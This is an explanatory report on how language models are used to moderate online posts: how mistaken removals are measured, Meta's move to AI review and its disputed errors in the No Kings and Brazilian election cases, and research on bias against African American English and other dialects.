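# Language model moderators and the suppression of unusual but legitimate speech

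## What does a language model moderator do, and when is a removal a mistake?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and accounts a website keeps, hides or removes under its rules. Paid reviewers and volunteers do some of this work, and software does a growing share. A language model moderator is a recent kind of moderation software. It uses a large language model, the text-predicting technology behind ChatGPT, to judge whether a post breaks a written rule, and then either advises a person or acts by itself.

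A moderator can mistakenly leave up a post that breaks the rules or take down legitimate speech. Speech is legitimate if the rules of the place allow it when read as the people who wrote them or the community intend. Removing or restricting such speech is over-enforcement, and human moderators do it too. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text and tend to do best with what is common in it, so their mistakes might mostly affect people whose dialect, vocabulary, opinions or local customs are unusual. Testing whether this happens requires care in defining a mistake.

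### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a member of a beekeeping group on a large social network writes, "Killed the queen on Sunday. Her daughters are much calmer now." Other beekeepers would find this routine, since keepers often deal with a bad-tempered colony by killing its queen and introducing a new one. But the network has a rule against threatening or celebrating violence.

That rule is part of a long document. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. Most of Meta's policy is detailed instructions for enforcement. Bluesky does not disclose the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers instead used the rules of Hive, the company whose software applies several of Bluesky's labels automatically.

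A model compares the post with the rule and returns a judgment. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then chooses whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and reviewers get the less certain cases. The beekeeper's post could therefore wait for review, be shown to fewer people or be deleted, and a run of similar judgments could end in a suspended account. A wrong judgment takes up half a minute of a reviewer's time if the post is queued, but the author loses the post if the removal is automatic. Meta is phasing in more advanced AI enforcement in 2026 and still promises users an appeal.

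The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give authors a statement of reasons for removals, demotions and suspensions. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the statement must identify the rule at issue, disclose any use of automated tools in the decision and tell the author how to contest it. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It may not settle them by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. The Act does not require this supervision for the original decision, and it exempts small companies from the complaint duty.

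Fully automatic first decisions are common. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects the statements of reasons, showed about 3.8 billion of them for a six-month period in 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That figure is weak evidence about language models in particular, because it covers product listings as well as posts and counts any software as automation, even a list of banned words.

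### From banned words to written policies

The keyword filter, a list of banned words, is the oldest of the three technologies in use. It searches a post for those strings of letters and ignores everything else. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. A filter with "killed" on its list would flag the beekeeper's post every time but miss any post that spelled the word "k1lled".

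A trained classifier uses examples instead of the list. Annotators label thousands of posts according to the platform's guidelines, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. The model then gives each new post a category or a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the boundary between allowed and prohibited posts from the annotators' labels. Changing the rules therefore requires more training, usually on new labels. The classifier also has little useful evidence for judging a way of talking that was rare among the examples or that the annotators misunderstood.

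The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a service from Google's unit Jigsaw. A website sends it a comment and receives a score for qualities such as toxicity or attacks on identity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and customers will get no direct help in moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure as a problem of measurement infrastructure, because studies of online speech and of language models have used Perspective's scores as a standard measure. Findings about classifiers like Perspective may not apply to the language models that are replacing them.

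With a language model, the platform can supply its rules directly instead of labelled examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named this method. The prompt, the text a model receives as input, contains an instruction, the policy and the post, and the model answers with a label and perhaps a reason. The platform can change the policy by editing a paragraph. The model also draws on knowledge from its training, which for a large model probably includes a fair amount about subjects such as bees. This knowledge is the main reason to hope for fewer false alarms than with a classifier or a filter.

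With this method, a policy's wording can affect decisions in ways its writer did not intend. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 requests for music playlists, which moderators had already labelled, under several versions of the same policy. Accuracy was 78.90% with a version that differed from the original in punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise one, a difference well within chance. Yet the two versions produced different decisions on some of the same requests. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would see almost no change, even though some users would lose posts that the other version would have left up.

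GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and newer ones seem steadier. Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt contained and found that 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same. They also asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. Many of the other rules may not have applied to these posts, and the reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every sentence in a long policy affects a model's decisions.

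Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the platform's policy is only one layer of instruction. Instructions from the company that built the model take priority, so a platform that believes it is setting hard rules is really adding requests to a set of instructions it does not fully control. They conclude that such models should assist human decisions, not replace them, partly because a model cannot answer for a removal as a moderator can.

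### Guard models

An alternative to general-purpose models is guard models, which are language models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe under a list of harm categories. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe flag with one of 14 hazard categories, while Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a given policy. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers and names no category, so a writer could not learn from its output which rule was in question. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, which are quite different from posts between people.

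A specialist moderation model can wrongly flag more posts than a general-purpose one. Majumdar and colleagues gathered 1,000 posts from news media, universities, government bodies and similar accounts, and their annotators found no violation in any of them. Llama Guard 4, a specialist model, flagged 15.3% of the posts using its own categories. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) credits the Llama Guard family with accepting a new policy in the prompt without retraining, which would combine the strengths of specialist and general-purpose models. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard 4 flagged 4.5%, but the general-purpose model from which Meta had made it flagged only 2.0%. Four stronger general-purpose models with the full policy flagged none.

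Guard models trained to follow whatever policy they are given have not yet solved the problem either. Shieldstral, a 2026 model of this type, flagged 34% of a random sample of Bluesky posts, while annotators found violations in under 3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also follows whatever policy it is given, but OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it. It is also slow. For its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to a slower reasoning model. A decision attributed to "a language model" therefore often involves several systems.

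### Counting the mistakes

Percentages like these are easy to misread because people use "error rate" for several different things. In the random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, for example, annotators judged that 2.7% broke a rule. The best model in the test, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy in its prompt, caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Rounded to whole posts, those rates are roughly as follows.

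| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Legitimate | 15 | 958 | 973 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

The 15 legitimate posts that the model flagged are false positives, and the 9 violations it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate posts that the model wrongly flags, here 15 out of 973, or 1.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 out of 33, or about 55%. If the platform removed everything the model flagged, precision would also be the share of removals that were correct. A company could therefore truthfully say that its system leaves more than 98% of legitimate posts alone, even though nearly half of the posts it flags are legitimate. This happens because violations are rare, so even a small share of the 973 legitimate posts is nearly as many as the 18 violations the model caught.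 On a platform with ten million legitimate posts a day, the same false positive rate would mean about 150,000 wrong flags daily.

High precision can hide a very high false positive rate. Majumdar and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.5 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, of which the annotators judged 83.7% to be real violations. Precision rose to 88%, but the published rates imply that the model flagged roughly two thirds of the legitimate posts. These were hard cases that Bluesky's own moderation had already mislabelled, and precision was high only because there were few of them.

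The false positive rate is also an average, so it depends on whose posts are included. For the same model, it was zero on posts from established organisations, about 1.5% on the random sample and far higher on the borderline set. A model can have a low overall rate and still have a high one for a small group of speakers. The annotations are also limited, because the researchers labelled the posts themselves, without professional moderators, and judged each post separately from its thread.

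When a system scores posts, the platform chooses a threshold above which it flags or removes them. Raising the threshold spares more legitimate posts but lets more violations through. Bluesky's deployed system flagged posts very cautiously. In the random sample, all its flags were correct, but it caught only about one violation in eight. A language model that answers with only a label has no visible threshold, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Adding detailed enforcement rules to a prompt that only listed the labels roughly halved how often models flagged posts.

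The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Standard templates for those reports have applied since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The Act's wording does not specify which of these rates a company should report.

### Bad enforcement and bad rules

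All of these measures require knowing which posts are legitimate, and that depends on the rule being applied and how it is interpreted. When an unusual post disappears, one of three different things may have happened.

The model may have misread the post. If it mistook the beekeeper's queen for a woman, the rule against celebrating violence was clear enough, but the model applied it to an event that had not happened. Better background knowledge would fix this, as would simply including the group's name in the prompt.

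The rule may be vague. Suppose the beekeeping group also asks members to "be respectful", and someone writes, "This is the worst advice I have read all year and it will kill your bees." The comment's meaning is clear, but the model has to decide whether blunt criticism is disrespectful. Chance and Chang call written policies "inherently underspecified", since no author can foresee every case, so the model has to interpret the rule each time it judges a post. Removing the comment is a mistake if the group's founders meant to allow bluntness, but often nobody has decided. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts that one model had labelled rude and another safe. Two of the researchers independently chose the better label for each post, and they agreed in only 40% of cases. The rule may have no intended meaning for some of those posts, so a count of "errors" among them partly measures differences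 of taste between annotators.

The rule itself may also forbid the unusual view. If the group bans all arguments against chemical treatment for mites, and a member posts a careful case for leaving hives untreated, removing the post enforces the rule correctly. One can think the ban foolish or illiberal, but the people who wrote it are responsible for that. A more accurate model would be worse for the dissenting member because it would miss fewer such posts.

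Only misreadings and unintended readings of a vague rule are enforcement errors, so a drop in some kind of speech after a platform automates its moderation does not by itself show that the model makes mistakes. The cause of an unwanted removal can be hard to identify even for someone who has read the rule. Palla and colleagues point out that when a prompted model gives an unwanted result, the fault may lie in the policy's language, in the model's interpretation of it or in some interaction of the two.

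### Four kinds of speech at risk

Moderation researchers have studied dialect more than any other kind of unusual speech, and African American English (AAE) most of all. AAE is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. For example, someone might write under a singer's video, "She stay killin them high notes, I'm dead." In AAE, "stay" marks something a person does all the time, and the comment is praise. A system trained on few such sentences, or mostly on ones labeled as hostile, might score it as violent or rude.

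Slurs raise a different difficulty, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it was coined to insult use it without contempt, as when a gay man captions a photo of his friends "Us old queers clean up nicely." People also quote slurs, typically to report abuse they have suffered. Whether a removal is a misreading or the result of a vague rule can depend on the system. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, and Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading of that definition would spare reclaimed uses. ShieldGemma's policy mentions racial slurs by name but allows positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether a reclaimed slur breaks the rule.

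A heterodox opinion is a view that the rules permit but that most people or most experts in a setting reject. For example, a commenter on a local news site might argue that the town should abolish compulsory schooling. Nearly every reader may find the idea appalling, but it doesn't break any rule against harassment or false statements of fact. The comment is easy to understand, so the danger is that a model mistakes an unwelcome conclusion for a harmful one.

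Other speech is normal only inside one community, like the beekeeper's remark about the queen. An outsider would understand every word of it and still get the meaning wrong. The group's name and its readers' habits make the post innocent, but a model that receives only the post's two sentences has to infer both.

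## How often do platforms remove legitimate posts by mistake?

### Meta's published error rate

Meta first published a worldwide figure for mistaken removals in December 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them and estimated that it had removed less than 0.1% of the total by mistake.

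These figures are only limits, so estimating how many legitimate posts were removed requires an assumption. Suppose Meta removed 0.9% of all posts and 10% of those removals were mistakes. For every 100 billion posts, it would have removed 900 million, including 90 million legitimate ones. Nearly all posts are legitimate, so the false positive rate would be about 0.09%. Someone who posted once a day would lose a legitimate post about once every three years, but Meta would wrongly remove about a million posts a day for every 100 billion posted in the quarter.

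Meta's precision is not directly comparable with the 55% that the best language model achieved on Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, though it looks much better. The researchers counted flags for everything in Bluesky's policy, including rudeness, while Meta counted only removals, many of them presumably easy cases such as obvious spam. High precision can also come from caution, as it did for Bluesky's own system. And because Meta defines precision as a share of removed content, a post that it wrongly shows to fewer people does not count as a mistake.

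People also have to decide which removals were correct, and retraining them can change the statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an example from a related measure, the prevalence of prohibited content. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and new workflows that changed how reviewers labelled samples. Precision presumably depends on similar labels. If reviewers misread a dialect in the same way as the system that removed the posts, they will count its mistakes as correct removals, and the reported precision will go up. Meta says it is starting to use AI to measure prevalence too. If it ever checked removals with models like the ones that made them, the figures would not include mistakes caused by misreadings the models shared.

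### What an average can hide

Suppose that 2% of legitimate posts come from one group, perhaps speakers of a dialect, and that Meta wrongly removes their posts at five times the rate for everyone else, while the overall rate stays at 0.09%. If everyone else's rate is *x*, then 0.98*x* + 0.02 × 5*x* = 0.09%, which makes *x* about 0.083% and the group's rate about 0.42%. The totals below treat all 100 billion posts as legitimate, which changes the results very little.

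| | Legitimate posts | Wrongly removed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 2 billion | 8.3 million | 0.42% |
| Everyone else | 98 billion | 81.7 million | 0.08% |
| Total | 100 billion | 90 million | 0.09% |

A member of the group who wrote ten posts and comments a day would lose about 15 a year, while anyone else who wrote as many would lose about three. Platforms often suspend accounts after repeated violations, so members of the group could also be suspended more often.

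If Meta brought the group's error rate down to everyone else's, the overall rate would fall from 0.09% to 0.083%, and precision would rise from 90% to 90.7%. Meta could report precision of "more than 90%" both before and after, and nobody outside the company could tell that anything had changed. The fivefold gap is only an illustration, but the published averages would look much the same with or without it.

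An average over a quarter can hide a bad week in the same way. In its report on the last quarter of 2025, Meta describes its rate of mistakes as consistent, except that a bug increased false positives by over 100% "during a very brief period". If that period was a week and the rate was otherwise 0.09%, the bug would have caused the removal of at least 7 million extra legitimate posts for every 100 billion posted that quarter. The rate for the quarter would have been only about 0.097%, still under the 0.1% that Meta reports.

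Meta's summaries of the two reports do not break mistakes down by language, dialect, country or rule, or separate the decisions of language models from those of older software or people. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools for each official EU language. Those figures would help show whether the tools work worse in Maltese, for example, but not whether they work worse in African American English, because all dialects of English would be counted together.

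### Language models take over half the reviews

The precision figures are also from 2025, when Meta was still mostly testing language models for enforcement. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026), Meta announced that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would rely less on outside companies for reviewers, but people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

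The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June Meta had shifted about half of its review requests from people to language models, with a goal of 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises the same reporting but omits the limit to some categories, which makes the plan sound considerably larger. Half of review requests is not half of all removals, since older software was already removing posts without human review.

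Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that some of the people who left had judged whether accounts broke the rules and handled appeals.

Meta's main evidence for the change is a comparison with human reviewers. In a statement to the Guardian, which Dupré (2026) quotes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the company said that on average its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. This most likely means the systems wrongly remove 13% fewer posts. If human reviewers made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, the systems would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones. The share of removals that are correct would rise modestly, from 90% to about 92%,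 and roughly one in twelve would still be wrong.

If "mistakes" includes missed violations, however, the models could remove more legitimate posts than people do. Suppose human reviewers catch 800 of 1,000 violations, miss 200 and wrongly remove 90 legitimate posts, so they make 290 mistakes. Models that caught 880 of the violations would miss 120. They could wrongly remove 132 legitimate posts, 47% more than the people did, and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta generally uses "mistakes" to mean wrongful removals, so it probably didn't mean this, but its statement fits both readings.

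The comparison is also an average. In the example of the group with 2% of the posts, a 13% fall would bring total wrongful removals from 90 million to about 78 million. The total could fall that much even if mistakes against the group doubled, as long as mistakes against everyone else fell by a quarter.

There is some reason to expect the new systems to do better. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures". A model that could do this would make fewer mistakes about beekeepers and speakers of African American English. But a system can cover a language without judging it accurately, and the March announcement gives no test results for these abilities. In one test it does report, the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did and made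 over 60% fewer mistakes. Other tests involved scams, stolen accounts and people impersonating celebrities.

In its fuller description of the new systems, Meta illustrates their grasp of context and nuance with one example, in which a system recognised a fake sporting-goods shop from its genuine logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address. This ability is useful, but it is weak evidence that the system would understand why "I'm dead" is praise. Meta also says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This is a sensible test for most posts, but for posts in an unfamiliar dialect or from a small community, its reliability depends on how well the reviewers know that dialect or community.

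Employees who talked to the Guardian for a November 25, 2026 story were much less positive. According to Dupré's summary, they said the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. "It's been really a mess," one insider said, describing attempts to contact teams that no longer existed. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that political affiliation affects enforcement.

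The employees deal with particular cases and languages, so they may well see problems that don't show up in a company-wide average. But they give no counts, and the effects of the software are difficult to separate from those of the layoffs. A team half its former size would leave more mistakes uncorrected even if the software made no more of them. Meta's average and the employees' complaints could also both be accurate, if the new systems do better in English and other widely used languages but worse in the rest. Error rates by language would largely settle the disagreement.

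The only count from outside Meta comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate in 2026 was about six times that of 2025. These numbers are a reason to investigate, but they cannot be turned into an error rate, because the group records only the cases it learns about and some of the takedowns may have been correct. The group may also learn about more cases as it becomes better known, which could account for some of the increase.

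### Which system made the mistake?

Even when Meta admits a mistake, it can be unclear whether a language model was involved. In July 2026 the New York Times asked the company about five wrongly banned accounts. One belonged to Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business and had nearly a million followers. Meta had banned her for fraud and deception in March, the same month it announced its new language model systems. A spokesman replied that Meta's older tools had made all five bans, The Next Web reports. If so, the bans are evidence about automated enforcement but not against the new models. Nobody outside Meta can check which tool was responsible.

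Platforms sometimes ban people wrongly for reasons other than misjudging their speech. After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, she lost them over alleged child exploitation material. A system that classified her own posts correctly might still have banned her.

The most prominent dispute of the autumn was about No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. On October 17, 2026, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. The administrators did not regain full access until after 5:30 p.m., about four hours after the suspension began. Many people suspected censorship, and the advocacy group Common Cause called the suspension censorship (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

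Meta gave two explanations in two days for the No Kings Instagram suspension. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that a tool running on Anthropic's language model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) quotes him as saying that these bursts of requests "resembled automated bot traffic". About an hour after the suspension, an automated review found that it was a mistake.

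On either explanation, Meta's system reacted to how fast the account was acting, not to the content of its posts. The only language model in Meta's version of events was the one doing the reading. The mistake still silenced legitimate speech, but a better understanding of political speech would not have prevented it. The coalition also said it had received reports of restricted or inaccessible #NoKings and early-voting posts across Meta's platforms. If those reports were accurate, a security system acting on one account would not explain them.

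One mistake in Brazil involved misreading content, at least at first. On September 23, Meta disabled the advertising account of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's re-election campaign for just over an hour. According to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026), the company told the campaign that some of its activities broke the rules but did not say which activities or which rules. Meta restored the account after the campaign appealed.

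*Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições* (Abrão, 2026) reports Meta's later explanation. Under an agreement with the Brazilian attorney general's office, Meta was running an automated search for scam ads that posed as government programmes. Its algorithms mistook a legitimate campaign ad for a scam. After that mistake, another part of the system wrongly treated earlier restrictions on the account as serious violations and blocked the whole account. "Algorithms" could mean a language model or an older classifier. Meta also pointed out that the agreement had anticipated that stricter filters would catch some legitimate ads.

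Lula's campaign complained about many other faults, several of them unrelated to enforcing rules on posts. Wallace reports that Meta's automatic translation turned a comment calling the rival candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula* describes a court filing in which Meta said an error in counting views affected users in more than 100 countries. The campaign also said that Meta's chatbot refused to make images of Lula while making favourable ones of Bolsonaro. Meta blamed a gap in the chatbot's filter, which blocked the candidates' usual names but sometimes missed a common first name combined with a candidate's election number. It said the gap affected both men.

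The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's claim that they were technical. But a technical error can easily affect one side more. A sitting president's campaign has good reason to advertise government programmes, so a filter for fake programmes will probably flag its ads by mistake more often than a challenger's, even if Meta designed the filter to be politically neutral.

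*Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) describes leaked company records of faults that affected Lula's Instagram account but not Bolsonaro's. Comments did not appear, shared stories lasted only six seconds and the profile was missing from searches. Some faults continued after Meta had tried to fix them, and the company had not explained all the causes. Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula’s accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026) adds that, according to the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, employees acknowledged in internal messages that restrictions had hurt his accounts. These reports show that the accounts were harmed, but not that anyone intended the harm or that a language model caused it.

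The proposed remedies would mostly help prominent accounts. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, asked why the No Kings accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives high-profile accounts extra human review. It also said specialist reviewers should have handled the action against Lula's ad accounts. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would check, within two hours, any restriction its software placed on a presidential campaign's ad account.

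In late April, an AI system at Meta flagged three job listings from the Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small Brazilian newspaper, as fraudulent, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. The newspaper's managers said they had verified the jobs with the employers before publishing them. Meta suspended the newspaper's Facebook page, which the editors had started in 2011 and had 45,000 followers.

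## Are people who write in dialect flagged more often?

Meta doesn't publish error rates by dialect, so the evidence about speakers of African American English (AAE) comes from experiments. The most influential ones, from 2019, tested classifiers that are now outdated, but they show how moderation software can come to treat a dialect as offensive.

### How annotators' mistakes reached the classifier

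Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, where they looked for the source of such scores in the labels people give to training examples.

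Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Nearly half of the larger collection's labellers lived in Venezuela, so many of them may never have encountered African American English (AAE). To estimate which tweets were in AAE, Sap and colleagues used a program that compares a tweet's words with those common in areas that are mostly Black or mostly white according to the census. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35).

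These correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were wrong. Both collections deliberately included tweets with words from a list of hateful terms, so their AAE tweets were not typical. But the labels led classifiers to wrongly flag AAE tweets more often than others. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the smaller collection and tested it on tweets that annotators had not considered offensive. It labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white users. A classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the others.

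The classifiers were therefore harsher than the annotators. So many AAE tweets in the training data were labelled "offensive" that features of the dialect predicted the label, and the classifiers applied it to harmless tweets with the same features. The true error rate may have been even higher, because flagging a harmless tweet that the annotators had mislabelled counted as a correct detection.

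Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. The annotators labeled no more than about 12% of the AAE tweets inoffensive, so the classifier could be wrong about nearly half of those and still have higher accuracy on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether knowing more about the speaker affected how annotators labeled tweets. They took a sample of 1,351 tweets and asked separate groups of crowdworkers whether each tweet could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and another saw the author's likely race. The share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets was 42.5% with no added information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. Fewer workers found the tweets offensive to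 themselves, and only the information about race clearly changed that share, lowering it from 26.9% to 18.0%.

The experiment shows that what annotators know affects their labels, but it doesn't show exactly which knowledge matters. The instructions for the two informed groups also said that certain words are harmless in AAE, which partly told the workers what answer to give. About three quarters of them were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also did not train a new classifier on the new labels to see whether it made fewer errors.

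Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps in classifiers trained on five collections of labelled tweets. They tested the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with Black users ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in language associated with white users ("white-aligned"). The largest gaps came from a collection that Davidson had helped to build. Its classifier labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones, and labelled 4.9% and 1.9% hate speech. Even the classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, who knew a lot about prejudice, flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

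Nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive, so the percentages show how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly. The two groups may also use certain words at different rates, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with a form of the n-word that is usually friendly in AAE, one classifier labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones hate speech. A few common words therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference in flagging.

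### Do language models have the same problem?

The classifiers of Davidson and colleagues used only words and short phrases. Toxic-bert is a partial test of whether a model with a broader knowledge of English does better. It is a trained classifier, but its makers started from BERT, an early Google language model, and trained it on labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. For "identity hate", the AAE average was 8.8 times the Standard English average.

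The 8.8-fold difference is less alarming than it sounds, because the average toxicity scores were only 0.046 and 0.005. A platform using toxic-bert would not necessarily remove nine times as many AAE posts. Half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less, so a minority with high scores pulled the average up. Still, AAE tweets were more likely to exceed the threshold wherever it was set, except at the extremes. However, Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so some of the supposed false positives may have been real insults.

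A language model with the policy in its prompt does not need labelled moderation examples, so it cannot learn annotators' mistakes from them, but it could pick up similar mistakes earlier, during its own training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues showing that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that automated filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it. It also cites Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, tend to give higher scores to Standard English. A toxicity filter that misjudges AAE could therefore affect a language model even if the model was never trained on moderation labels.

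The broadest test on English dialects measured disinformation detection. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used a program with 189 grammatical rules to rewrite true and false statements in 50 dialects, from Appalachian to Singaporean English. The rewriting changed the grammar but not the facts, so a good detector should have given both versions the same verdict. The six language models in the test, none larger than 8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged more true statements than in the original versions in all 48 dialects with reported results for this comparison. The average increase was 8.3 percentage points.

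Across the detectors, Lucas and colleagues analysed about 31,000 errors that appeared only when the text was in dialect. False alarms outnumbered missed disinformation by 6.5 to 1. In 81% of the false alarms, the detector's confidence was above 95%, so a platform could not have prevented many of them by raising its threshold.

Detectors trained only on Standard English also missed more human-written false statements in 33 of the 50 dialects. After training on dialect text, detectors instead wrongly flagged more legitimate statements in 43 of the 50. Both kinds of error can occur when a detector relies on the style of false claims, because it may fail to find that style in a dialect or mistake the dialect for it. People who write in dialect could therefore lose more legitimate posts and get less protection from harmful ones.

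These numbers may not apply directly to a platform. The program turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which few people would post in any dialect. Its developers report that native speakers accepted over 95% of its changes, and Lucas and colleagues expect real dialect to cause even more errors because it also differs in vocabulary and tone. But the errors could equally come from sentences that no speaker would write. The paper also reports that Mistral-7B was the best language model in the test, with a score of 78.3%, and that it missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect. Under the scoring method the paper describes, these figures cannot both be true of the same test.

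The size of the models also matters. Several models often gave no usable verdict, which leads to a removal only if the platform treats a missing verdict as a violation. The strong general-purpose models that did best in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky tests may also handle dialect better, but none of the experiments described here tested a current leading model on real AAE posts using a platform's rules.

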